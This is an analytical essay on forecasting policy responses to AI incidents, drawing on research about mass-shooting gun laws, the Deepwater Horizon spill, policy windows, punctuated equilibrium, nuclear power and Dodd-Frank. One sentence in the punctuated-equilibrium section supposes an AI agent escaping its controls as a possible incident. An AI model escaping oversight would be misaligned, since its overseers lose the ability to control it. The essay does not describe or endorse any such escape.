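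Fewer than one in six firearm bills became law over the whole period, and the number of laws enacted rose only 9% after a shooting, which could have been chance. Counting the AI bills that legislators introduce after an incident would therefore greatly exaggerate the incident's effect.

To find out which way the laws went, the researchers hired people to read summaries of them without knowing the state, the year or the party in power. The results differed sharply by party:

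| In the year after a mass shooting | Republican-controlled legislatures | Democratic-controlled legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not statistically significant |
| Firearm laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not statistically significant |
| Laws loosening gun restrictions | 115% more | Fewer, not statistically significant |
| Laws tightening gun restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

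The 115% figure is relative to a small base, since the average state enacted fewer than one law a year that both readers agreed clearly tightened or loosened gun restrictions. The readers disagreed about nearly half of all the laws, and the researchers left those out of this part of the analysis. The estimates for tightening are also imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to more tightening under both parties, but that result depends on 11 cases.

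Florida's response to the Parkland school shooting was mixed. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a high school there. Within a month, the Republican legislature had raised the minimum age for buying a rifle and let courts take guns from people they judged dangerous. The next year it allowed classroom teachers to carry guns, which one Republican representative defended as letting "the good guys" stop the bad ones. Legislators concerned about AI could make much the same argument. If a criminal used an AI system to attack hospitals, legislators might fund more capable systems to defend the hospitals, and supporters of a halt would have helped create the alarm that led to that spending.

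Voters near the shootings did not obviously want looser laws. Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that Republicans lost 1.7 percentage points of the vote in counties where mass shootings happened. The loss was local, and a Republican majority in a state legislature can easily survive it. Luca and his colleagues suggest that organisation explains more of the difference. Supporters of gun rights were more likely to write letters and give money, and gun-control groups together had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. The researchers also tested whether gun ownership explained the pattern and found no sign that it did.

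Which side is better prepared can change. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control advocates had since become better organised, and that he expected them to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made news. If he is right, the results for 1989 to 2014 may not predict what the same legislatures will do now. A forecaster working on AI should likewise look for recent changes in each side's staff, money and drafted bills.

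### How far opinion moved after the Deepwater Horizon spill

Bishop (2013), in *Context and Place Effects in Environmental Public Opinion*, measured opinion on offshore drilling before and after the spill by combining several organisations' polls into a monthly series from April 2009 to December 2011. Opposition to drilling and the importance people gave to the environment both rose sharply in April and May 2010. Both were close to their earlier levels by August, although opposition settled slightly higher than before. Bishop estimates that the main shift lasted three to six months.

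He also used a survey that asked largely the same people about drilling in September 2008 and again in the autumn of 2010. Strong support for drilling fell from 44% to 20%, and opposition rose from 24% to 35%. The spill probably caused only part of this change. The monthly series had mostly returned to normal by the second survey. Petrol prices were also at historic highs in 2008, and people who cared a lot about them were more likely to favour drilling. Even after the spill, most Americans supported drilling.

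The spill also produced supporters of drilling. In 2008, people in counties with offshore drilling and many oil jobs had much the same views on drilling as similar people elsewhere. By 2010, they were far more favourable to it than those people were. In Bishop's model, for a politically moderate person in such a county who had mildly opposed drilling in 2008, two more oil jobs per 1,000 cut the chance of opposing it in 2010 by over 30 percentage points. Living in a county that the oil had reached made no clear difference, though the survey included few such people.

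Something similar could happen with AI in places that depend on developers or data centres for jobs and tax revenue. People there may tell pollsters they favour caution while the question is abstract, then change their minds once an incident makes a halt a real possibility. A poll taken before an incident could miss this opposition, and local legislators would be the first to hear it.

The spill seems to have changed opinions about drilling more than general attitudes to the environment. *Environmental attitudes in the aftermath of the Gulf Oil Spill* (Farrow, Brinson and colleagues, 2016) compared national survey answers from 616 Americans about a year before the spill and 790 about six months after it began. It found no significant change in agreement with ten statements such as "humans are abusing the environment". The University of New Hampshire's *Gulf Coast Residents Say BP Oil Spill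 Changed Their Environmental Views* reports a separate survey in which about a quarter of residents in affected parts of Louisiana and Florida said the spill had altered their views on other environmental issues. These residents lived much closer to the damage, but they were also recalling how their views had changed, which is less reliable than asking the same questions before and after.

Public opinion sometimes changes permanently. Farrow and colleagues cite research by Eric Smith, who found that support for nuclear power in California fell by 12% after Three Mile Island and stayed down. Yet Birkland judged that the accident had less concrete policy results than the *Exxon Valdez* spill. A lasting change in opinion is evidently not enough to produce a law, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a law is likely throughout six months of elevated concern.

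Who is in power may affect public demand more than a disaster does. Bishop built a yearly index of Americans' support for environmental action from 1974 to 2011. In his main estimates, a major environmental incident raised the index by about 2.5 points that year, while a change from a Democratic to a Republican president raised it by about 7 points over the longer run. What the government had done mattered much less once he accounted for the president's party, apparently because people assumed Republicans would protect the environment less. If AI follows this pattern, electing a president who sounds cautious could reduce pressure for restrictions, whether or not that president restricts anything.

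### Four things to check

A proposal is ready if officials could adopt it within weeks. For a halt on training, the text would have to define which training runs it covers, who checks them, and what would end the halt. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause but did not include a draft bill. Cairney and Zahariadis note that proposals that work under existing law are more attractive than those that need a new statute, so a forecaster should also find out what the president or an agency can already do. The moratorium on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon explosion existed largely because the Interior Department imposed it without waiting for Congress.

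That moratorium also shows why a forecaster should list everyone who can block a measure. A federal judge blocked the first version in June 2010, after companies serving the drilling industry sued. The department issued another in July and lifted it on 12 October, nearly six months after the explosion. A committee chair in Congress can refuse to schedule a bill, 41 senators can usually prevent a vote on it, and the president can veto it. A British government with a secure majority faces fewer obstacles, so a few weeks of pressure may achieve more in Britain than in Washington.

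The legislative calendar is easier to predict. Congress must renew some laws and pass some spending bills by a deadline, and legislators routinely attach other proposals to them. The windstorm programme of 2004 became law this way. The annual defence bill is the most useful example, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, usually in December.

In the earlier invented example, an incident's 17-point excess of attention halves every six weeks. About 4 points remain when the defence bill passes if the incident happens in late September, but less than a tenth of a point remains if it happens in mid-January, or just under 3 points if attention fades along the slowest of the curves considered earlier. However, a January incident gives supporters time to persuade the committees, which write most of the bill by the summer, whereas a September incident leaves them trying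 to influence the final negotiations. Elections can also replace the people a campaign has spent months persuading.

Finally, the industry will usually offer its own remedy, which can end the opportunity for restrictions by making the problem seem fixed. Within days after BP stopped the leak in July 2010, four other oil companies announced a $1 billion system for containing future deepwater blowouts. The system addressed a real weakness, since BP had taken 87 days to control the well, but it did not limit the amount of drilling. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including testing their systems before release, but none of the commitments limited how large a model they could train.

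After an AI incident, developers will probably propose better containment, outside audits or faster reporting. These measures could do more for safety than a badly drafted halt. A forecaster needs to judge whether legislators would accept such a proposal as an answer to the problem. They are more likely to accept it if it is specific, comes early and has the support of some of the industry's usual critics.

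### Whether anyone can predict a window

The standard criticism of Kingdon is that his windows explain policy changes only after they have happened. The analyst says that a window was open if a law passes, and that the streams failed to join if none does. The political scientist Paul Sabatier was among those who complained that the windows appear like a *deus ex machina*, the god lowered onto the stage to resolve a plot. Cairney and Zahariadis concede that researchers have not fully explained how anyone knows a window has opened.

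A review cited by Cairney and Zahariadis found 311 studies that applied Kingdon's theory between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries, but most of them used his ideas only superficially. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) add that Kingdon left it unclear who the actors in each stream are, so two researchers could study the same law and disagree about who had joined which streams.

Defenders reply that a flexible theory is useful because it can describe such different political systems, and that researchers can still make it specific enough to test. Cairney and Zahariadis offer five hypotheses. For example, they expect politicians to be more receptive to proposals that their party "owns", that fit the national mood and that powerful groups don't strongly oppose. In 2024, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis published a book-length guide to defining and measuring the theory's concepts.

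This is progress, but it helps a forecaster less than it seems to. The hypotheses identify what raises the chance of action, but not by how much. The fifth, which combines the others, concerns what entrepreneurs do "during open policy windows", so it assumes a window is already open, which is what a forecaster most needs to predict.

The defenders do better on timing when the window is scheduled. Budgets, elections and the expiry of laws have dates, so a forecaster can work out long in advance which of them would fall within a few months of an incident on any given date. The gun study suggests that the direction of policy change is partly predictable too. Even without knowing where the next mass shooting would happen, anyone could look up which party controlled a legislature. A forecaster who expected Republican legislatures to loosen their gun laws after a shooting would have been right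 more often than one who looked only at the size of the outcry.

Neither point helps much with an unscheduled window, because nobody knows how long it will stay open. As with decay estimates, the forecaster should write the forecast down before any incident happens. The forecaster should list the proposals that are ready, the people who could block them, and the next two or three dates on which a measure could pass. The forecaster should also define what would count as the window closing, such as a bill's main sponsor accepting an industry offer. If a law then passes on a date the forecaster had ruled out, or fails when everything seemed to be in place, something on the list was wrong.

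## Punctuated equilibrium: why policy stands still and then jumps

A bill can fail year after year and then pass within weeks, even though its supporters, its opponents and the legislative calendar have hardly changed. Baumgartner and Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium to explain both the repeated failure and the sudden success. They took the name from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

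### How a settled policy comes apart

The group that holds a policy monopoly usually consists of an agency, the congressional committee that oversees it and the industry they both deal with. Rules about who may take part keep others out. A favourable policy image makes the group's work seem sensible and outsiders' objections seem uninformed. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, describes how such groups avoid notice by arguing that the main problem is solved and that the remaining details are too dull or too technical for anyone else.

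Limited attention protects the monopoly. A president or a full legislature can consider only a few subjects at once, so a government handles hundreds by leaving most of them to specialists. While specialists have an issue to themselves, pressures tend to cancel out. If one interest gains ground, its rivals organise, and policy returns to roughly where it was. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare this to a thermostat, which turns on the heating when a room gets cold.

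This can end when the policy image changes. Any complicated issue has many aspects, and people consider only one or two of them at a time. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that specialists may know about an aspect for years while it plays no part in public debate, until an event or a campaign makes people notice it. A senator who values both economic growth and public safety might support a technology while everyone discusses it as a source of growth, then oppose it once they discuss it as a danger, without any change in values.

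A new image gives other institutions a reason to claim the issue. If people see a technology as a hazard, courts, health agencies and state governments can all say that it concerns them. Opponents whom the old group shut out look for the most receptive institution, a practice Baumgartner and Jones call venue shopping. They can usually find one in the United States because the boundaries between institutions are often in dispute.

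Each change then makes the next more likely. A new committee holds hearings, the hearings put critics in the news, and the news strengthens the new image and attracts more institutions. Officials also copy one another. In the 1990s Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco companies on a novel legal theory, and other states followed. Without needing a vote in Congress, the states got the companies to agree to pay hundreds of billions of dollars and to stop advertising on billboards.

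Cairney notes that, for Baumgartner and Jones, a punctuation may be a long explosive process started by an event, and policy may not settle again for a very long time.

If the theory is right, a forecaster should look at how people describe an AI incident as well as how many are thinking about it. Officials who see AI mainly as a race with China could treat an escaped AI agent as a reason to build better American systems. Attention would be high, but the image of AI that protects developers would not have changed.

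### American nuclear power before Three Mile Island

Baumgartner and Jones's best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. The monopoly consisted of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, the network around the commission controlled nuclear policy from 1947 to 1974. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1982) described the joint committee as aggressive and expansionist, and said that many basic decisions were made behind closed doors and announced afterwards. The policy image was very favourable. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991) that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter".

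To find out how this arrangement failed, they coded magazine articles listed in the *Readers' Guide* and stories in the *New York Times*, and collected data on congressional hearings, regulation and share prices.

According to Jones and Baumgartner, people had begun by the 1960s to connect nuclear power with environmental damage, dangers to workers and the spread of nuclear weapons. They attribute this change in its image partly to facts and partly to opponents' arguments. Supporters of the industry thought the press had treated it badly. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported on a study of 13 years of coverage in seven major news outlets, which found a "predominantly negative spin" and concluded that the coverage was unfair. The theory applies whether or not the coverage was fair, since an inaccurate image can also break up a monopoly.

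New rules and new venues followed. The National Environmental Policy Act took effect on 1 January 1970. That April, the commission published its policy for complying with the act, in which it proposed to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met water quality standards. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8* recounts that opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland challenged this policy in federal court. They won in July 1971, when the court ruled that the commission had to weigh environmental harm itself. The commission then had to rewrite its rules, and plant reviews across the country were delayed.

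Opponents also used the licensing process. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, the economist Linda Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and on plant costs. She attributed this effect to regulators' inability to settle how much risk society should accept.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Joint Committee lost its powers in 1977, and several other committees took over its subjects. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. Hudson, in *Subsystem collapse*, quotes Baumgartner and Jones, who used "collapse" to mean changes that let interests unfriendly to an industry intrude on its policy "in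 critical ways", and who added that there are degrees of collapse.

Utilities nearly stopped ordering plants at about the same time. The physicist Bernard Cohen, an advocate of nuclear power, wrote that orders peaked at nearly fifty a year in 1973–74 and then fell suddenly. Utilities ordered only a handful of plants after that and none after 1978. The fall in orders came before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

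The decline in orders is the hardest part of the case to interpret. Orders peaked several years after the image had begun to change and two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, which fits a theory in which pressure builds for years before policy changes. But the oil embargo of October 1973 also raised energy prices and slowed the growth in demand for electricity, while high interest rates made expensive plants harder to finance. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey, 2013) concludes that it was not, because the industry already faced major challenges, but this doesn't show that a new policy image caused those challenges. Linda Cohen's work measures a link between opposition and cost, though how much of the decline this link explains is still uncertain.

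Public opinion on nuclear power seems to have changed more slowly than policy. In 1971, according to the Los Angeles Times, 58% of Americans polled would have accepted a nuclear plant in their community. In June 1976 about two-thirds of California's voters rejected a ballot measure that would have restricted nuclear power more severely than the legislature just had. Opponents thus made much of their progress through courts, licensing hearings and legislatures before they had won over the public. The situation with AI is nearly the reverse, since most Americans already favour slower development but restrictions remain weak. An incident that moves opinion further may therefore matter less than a lawsuit or a state regulator that gives opponents a new place to act.

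*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the accident as an example of the public successfully demanding legislation. The accident did lead to stricter rules, including a requirement that plants have emergency evacuation plans. But by then the industry had already lost its friendly regulator and its committee, and its customers had almost stopped buying. After a similar accident in 1959, the commission might have held a closed inquiry and changed little. Comparisons with Three Mile Island therefore overstate the power of a single incident.

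### Friction and the distribution of policy change

One case can't show that policy usually behaves like this. Baumgartner and Jones's broader evidence comes from the statistics of policy change, and depends on the idea of friction. In the earth's crust, friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds. When they slip, the size of the earthquake depends on the pressure that has built up, not on any extra push at that moment. In government, the rules and procedures that make action difficult provide the friction, and political mobilisation provides the pressure.

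*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) works out what this should look like in data. Social conditions change in thousands of largely unrelated ways, so these changes should together form roughly a bell curve. If governments responded in proportion, policy changes would form one too. If friction holds policy back, there should be many tiny changes, fewer moderate ones than in a bell curve, and more very large ones.

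Kurtosis measures this pattern. The researchers preferred a version called L-kurtosis, which depends less on single extreme values. A bell curve scores about 0.123, and higher scores mean more tiny changes and more huge ones. They calculated it for 32 series from the United States, Belgium and Denmark, ranging from election results to budgets. For most of the American series, they sorted hearings, bills or laws into 19 subjects and measured how much each subject's share changed from year to year.

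They expected the scores to rise from inputs, such as elections and news coverage, through activities such as hearings and law-making, to budgets, where the most people have to agree. Averaging their published scores by stage gives:

| Average L-kurtosis (bell curve = 0.123) | Elections, news and protests | Hearings, bills, laws and similar | Budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
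| Belgium | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Denmark | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The Danish average for inputs uses a score of 0.25 for radio news, on the assumption that the printed 0.025 is a misprint, because the researchers state that every series scored higher than a bell curve would.

Budgets stand out for their abrupt changes in all three countries, although the United States divides power among many institutions and Denmark has a single parliamentary chamber. The French national budget shows a similar pattern as far back as 1820, even when the years of war and occupation are excluded. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones et al., 2009) extended the finding to more countries and found that local governments' budgets changed less abruptly than national ones.

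The expected rise before the budget stage is much weaker. It is small in Belgium and Denmark and absent from the American averages. American statutes score 0.25, the same as presidential elections and well below House hearings, at 0.33. The older measure of kurtosis shows a rise in the United States, but a few extreme values can distort it more easily. The evidence is strong that budgets stay still and then jump, but only suggestive that each additional procedure makes policy jumpier.

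There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to a restriction on AI training:

- The American law series measures how Congress divides its law-making among subjects. It can't show whether a particular law was strict. If Congress passes four laws on a subject one year and ten the next, the subject appears to have had a punctuation even if all ten were trivial.
- Small numbers can make changes look extreme without any friction, because a few additional laws are a large percentage increase in a subject that rarely has any.
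- The argument about the bell curve works only for a whole government. Baumgartner and colleagues say it doesn't hold for a single policy area, where a few shocks may dominate. If AI policy jumps, the reason may be that AI itself changed abruptly.

News coverage is also hard to explain by friction alone. Editors can easily drop one subject for another, yet large jumps are more common in the American, Belgian and Danish news series than a bell curve would predict. Baumgartner and colleagues accept that friction is only part of the explanation and that people copying one another could produce the same pattern. If friction caused a jump in support for restricting AI, pressure has been building and the response is overdue, but if copying caused it, there may have been little underlying pressure, and the enthusiasm could fade before a bill passes.

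Researchers have also made the stronger claim that budget changes follow an exact mathematical curve, the power law. They often checked this by looking for a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that such graphs can mislead. Breunig and Jones had worked on the earlier budget research, so the warning deserves attention. It doesn't affect the simpler finding, because L-kurtosis doesn't assume any particular curve. But a forecaster shouldn't use a power law to calculate the chance of an extreme change in AI policy.

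### Four small incidents and a threshold

A government could ignore several incidents and then react strongly to one that is no worse. Suppose, for example, an AI incident happens once a month for four months. Each adds 3 units of pressure, and officials act when the total reaches 10.

If officials remember everything, the pressure is 3 after one month, then 6, 9 and 12, so they act in the fourth month. If they forget each incident before the next, the pressure is 3 every month and they never act. The two governments look the same from outside for the first three months, so a forecaster who concluded in the third month that officials didn't care about AI incidents would be wrong about the government that acts a month later.

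The reaction in the fourth month may also seem out of proportion, because the last incident added only 3 units while officials are responding to all 12. Jones and Baumgartner describe this as policy having to "catch up" after errors have accumulated. If the law relieved the pressure, the next incident would start from a low level again, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the fourth incident alone that any incident of that size will now lead to a law.

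Real governments remember some things and lose others. Suppose the pressure from each incident decays exponentially, and the incidents continue every month:

| Half-life of the pressure | Month in which officials act |
|---|---|
| No forgetting | 4 |
| Six months | 4 |
| Three months | 6 |
| Two months | 11 |
| Six weeks | Never |

With a half-life of six weeks, the pressure levels off at about 8 units, because each month's losses eventually equal the 3 units that a new incident adds. The small difference between a half-life of six weeks and one of two months therefore decides whether officials ever act. The half-life of attention matters more when incidents repeat than after a single one, but it isn't the only thing that matters. Public attention may have a half-life of days or weeks, while a court case, an agency's investigation file or a committee's staff can preserve the case for action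 for years. An advocacy group that keeps a careful record of incidents may do more to bring about action after the fourth than a group that organises a large protest after the first.

The example also assumes that every incident creates the same pressure, which is doubtful if later ones get less coverage. If each creates only two-thirds as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 9 units, so officials never act, even if they forget nothing. Accumulated pressure can lead to action only if incidents stay alarming or the threshold falls.

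Thresholds change with circumstances. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that officials consider a problem more readily if they are already dealing with a related one, and less readily during a war or an economic crisis. The threshold can also depend on whether the people who would benefit vote for the governing party. If a recession raised the threshold in the example from 10 units to 13, officials who forgot nothing would act a month later. If an unrelated scandal about cyber security lowered it to 6, they would act in the second month. Nobody can measure the threshold beforehand, so the calculation shows what could happen but not when.

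### What this changes in a forecast

Forecasts that assume policy moves in proportion to pressure give too little probability to almost nothing happening, somewhat too little to a drastic change, and too much to a moderate response. Drastic changes are still rare. Years of inaction after AI incidents might mean that pressure is accumulating, but they might equally mean that officials have forgotten the incidents or that the threshold for action is very high. A quiet year is therefore not necessarily evidence that a halt on training is getting closer.

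The direction of a jump is uncertain too. Baumgartner and Jones's plan for their 1993 book includes a chapter contrasting issues that expand through enthusiasm with issues that expand through criticism. Enthusiasm creates policy monopolies, as it did for nuclear power, and criticism breaks them up. Public alarm doesn't guarantee that a monopoly will break up. Some mass shootings, for example, were followed by looser gun laws. A government can also overreact to vague information, as Jones and Baumgartner say the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

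Forecasting each institution separately is safer than making one forecast for "the government", because institutions need very different amounts of agreement to act. An American president can issue an executive order alone, whereas the Belgian cabinet adopts such orders as a group. A statute needs approval from many more people. The same series of incidents could therefore be enough for an order but far from enough for a law.

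Elections may be a poor guide to when policy will change. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study by Peter John and Will Jennings of the speeches in which British governments set out their plans for the coming year. Of the 27 largest shifts in priorities, only six came in the first year of a new government. This may be partly because British governments can win most votes in Parliament at any time. In the United States, a new president can act quickly, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order on AI. Forecasters should pay attention to elections without assuming that policy will stay still between them.

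A jump also tends to create institutions that outlast it, as Downs expected public alarm to do. Baumgartner and colleagues found that governments increased their attention to subjects more abruptly than they reduced it. They explain that officials start late on a new problem but, once they have an agency and a budget for it, often keep working on it long after it has become less serious.

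## Judging which restrictions outlast the attention

An agency that Congress creates during a burst of alarm may still be open decades later, but the rules it enforces may be much weaker by then. A forecaster therefore has to estimate separately whether a restriction will still exist once attention has gone and whether it will still restrict much.

### What a count of agencies can show

To test Downs's claim that institutions outlast the excitement, Peters and Hogwood used the official manual of the American government to record every change they could find in the structure of federal agencies between March 1933 and July 1982. They found 2,071 cases in which the government created an organisation, abolished one, or replaced one with another that did similar work. They sorted these changes by policy area and counted them by decade.

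Government activity had a clear peak in almost every policy area, but at different times. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s and welfare in the 1960s. In the areas where Peters and Hogwood thought they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. If government interest simply rose and fell, activity would have returned to about its old level. Much of the later activity was replacing existing organisations. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood explain that an existing organisation has staff and clients with something to lose, which changes the politics of any later decision about it.

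The 66% figure is less reliable than it looks. The "1930s" in the data cover less than seven years, while the "1970s" cover twelve and a half. The comparison includes education, although its busiest decade in the published table was the 1970s, which leaves no later period to compare. It omits housing, which peaked in the 1940s. Five areas in the table have data from both before and after their peak. Activity per year was higher after the peak than before it in defence, international affairs and welfare, but lower in housing and transport.

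The count also doesn't measure strictness. Abolishing an agency counts as activity just as creating one does, so a government that was dismantling its regulators would score highly. An agency could also lose half its inspectors without any change to its structure, and the count would stay the same. Peters and Hogwood acknowledged the problem, noting that the Army Corps of Engineers had greatly changed its approach to the environment without significant reorganisation. Their results are good evidence that government seldom drops an issue completely, but a restriction on AI training could become worthless even if the agency responsible for it survived for fifty years.

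### How a restriction weakens while the law stays

Financial regulation is a well-documented example. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, described a "regulatory sine curve" in which a crisis produces a strict law, officials implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and the legislature eventually cuts it back. He drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A crisis gives politicians a reason to organise the large group for a while, but the small group later regains its advantage.

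The main case in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. The act still stands, but Coffee showed how much of it had weakened within eight years. Regulators had not adopted some of the rules it required. For example, it told them to curb bonuses that encouraged bankers to take reckless risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and drafted new ones in 2016, but had adopted neither version when Coffee wrote.

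Congress also raised the asset threshold for close supervision of banks. The original act set it at $50 billion, and a 2018 law raised it in stages to $250 billion, which released about two dozen banks. Coffee thought $50 billion had probably been too low, but he pointed out that Countrywide, the largest American lender of high-risk mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, was also between them. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that the looser approach had impeded its supervision of the bank.

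Exemptions and definitions also weakened the Dodd-Frank Act's restrictions. The Volcker rule stops banks from trading for their own profit, and regulators presumed that any position a bank held for less than 60 days broke it. In 2018 they proposed dropping that presumption and widening the exceptions. Some banks had avoided other rules by moving trades to foreign subsidiaries. In 2011 a federal court struck down a rule giving shareholders more power over boards, after a business association sued. The act's new consumer protection agency lost influence when President Trump appointed a director who had called it a "sick, sad joke".

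A legislature can also leave a law in place but withhold the money to enforce it. Since December 2014, Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws, although the federal ban on marijuana remains. A small AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because the companies it supervised could pay the engineers it needed several times as much.

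AI rules can weaken even if nobody lobbies against them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learn to produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, a model that the rule would have covered can fall below the threshold. An official then has to notice and lower the threshold when few people are paying attention and the industry has reason to object.

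*Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu, 2013) recounts that the Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before Dodd-Frank passed, so that it could prepare to lobby the agencies that would write the rules. One financial lobbyist said the law settled "no more than 25 percent of the details". Lavertu examined 247 significant federal laws from 1947 to 1992, using Gallup's "most important problem" question to measure public attention. By one measure, laws on subjects that usually got little attention had 48% more provisions handing decisions to agencies than laws on subjects that usually got a lot.

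Most of that difference came from how much attention a subject typically received over the whole period, and much less from how much it was receiving when the law passed. If AI follows the pattern, a few months of alarm won't be enough to produce a detailed law, because everyone involved will expect the public to lose interest. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the data don't show what the lobbyists in each case expected. A forecaster can still check whether a bill defines the training runs it prohibits or leaves an agency to define them later.

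Coffee also suggested why Dodd-Frank weakened much faster than the laws passed after the 1929 crash, which lasted largely untouched until the 1980s. After 2008, the public had only a vague idea of who was to blame, the danger was abstract, and nearly everyone likes easy credit. A limit on AI training has the same disadvantages to some extent. The size above which a model may not be trained is as technical as the size above which a bank counts as too big to fail, and few voters would notice a change to it.

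He found much less retreat in Europe and attributed this to the European Union having no single party or election that could change its overall direction. If he is right, European rules would take longer to adopt and to remove.

### The argument that crisis laws last

The Yale law professor Roberta Romano takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that crises produce a ratchet, in which each new law adds to the previous ones and almost nothing is removed. Her reasons in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano 2024) include the limited agenda space that protects any standing restriction, legislators' reluctance to reopen subjects they regard as settled, and regulators' tendency to stick with existing rules.

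Regulated companies may come to like the rules. A large bank that has already paid to comply can benefit from keeping them, because the cost falls more heavily on smaller competitors and deters new ones. Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, said that burdensome regulation acted as "a bit of a moat" around his business. Large AI developers might similarly defend a licensing system that start-ups could not afford. They would have much less reason to defend a halt, which would stop them from selling better models while their competitors caught up.

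To test part of her theory, Romano took 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010 and found that ten came during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. She estimated that the odds of Congress passing such a law in a given year were nearly four times as high in those periods as at other times. The crisis laws also contained more regulation and were followed by more of it, although one of the three crises had a much smaller effect than the others. This is good evidence that crises lead to stricter laws, but weaker evidence that the laws stay strict. The list also ends with Dodd-Frank, so it doesn't cover what happened to that act afterwards.

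Romano's earlier work, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), reported figures that fit Coffee's argument fairly well. Four years after Dodd-Frank passed, regulators had finished 52% of the 398 rules it required and had not proposed 24%. They had missed 45% of their deadlines. Coffee blamed the industry's power, while Romano blamed intensive lobbying and the number and complexity of the rules, and thought that long delays often meant Congress had designed the provision badly.

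Romano is mostly right about whether a law survives. Even in 2018, when Republicans controlled both chambers, Congress amended Dodd-Frank but did not repeal it. Coffee is mostly right about whether a law stays strict, although he accepted that the remaining rules on bank trading and capital were clearly better than what existed before 2008. A forecaster can therefore give an AI statute a high chance of still being law in five years and a much lower chance of being as strict as when it passed.

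Romano's remedy would change that calculation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) summarises her proposal that laws passed in a crisis should expire unless legislators renew them after a review by independent experts. By then, legislators would know more about what caused the crisis. She also thinks companies would lobby less hard if they were sure of a second chance to change the law. The Regulatory Review reports Coffee's objection that financial institutions could capture the review. His objection would be even stronger for restrictions on AI training, because the review would take place when the public had mostly stopped paying attention and the companies still employed most of the experts.

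### Four countries that stopped nuclear power

Sweden, Italy, Germany and Japan all stopped building or running nuclear reactors after accidents, at least for a time. These halts are closer to a halt on AI training than banking rules are, because each stopped a technology that powerful companies wanted to use. But the four countries were not typical of those with nuclear power, since France kept building reactors after Chernobyl. The polls quoted below measure opinion, which is a poor substitute for salience.

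Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. All three options on the ballot involved giving it up eventually, according to Bergenäs's *Sweden Reverses Nuclear Phase-out Policy*. Parliament decided to finish the reactors under construction, which doubled the number from six to twelve, then build no more and close them all by 2010. EBSCO's *Sweden and nuclear power* notes that none of the options had included that date. After fallout from Chernobyl reached Sweden in 1986, parliament added a timetable under which one reactor at Barsebäck would close in 1995 and one at Ringhals would follow, according to *The Chernobyl plant*, a history published by the state power company, Vattenfall.

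The timetable lasted three years. Industry and trade unions objected to the cost and the job losses. Bergenäs quotes one estimate of more than 200 billion kronor and 50,000 to 100,000 jobs. Two reactors did close, in 1999 and 2005, but upgrades to the other ten had replaced most of the lost capacity by the end of 2008, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*, an industry source.

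Swedish support for phasing out nuclear power fell from 75% in 1986 to 31% around 2010, according to University of Gothenburg surveys reported in SlashGear's *Sweden Is Changing It's Mind About Nuclear Energy*. Bergenäs reports that 62% supported the nuclear programme in early 2009. In 2010 parliament partly lifted the ban on new reactors, allowing companies only to replace existing ones (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026), and in 2023 it removed the cap of ten reactors. The ban had lasted thirty years, but Sweden never came close to keeping its promise to close every reactor. Four more reactors closed between 2016 and 2020 because they had become unprofitable, which their owners blamed on a tax on nuclear capacity and the cost of new safety requirements.

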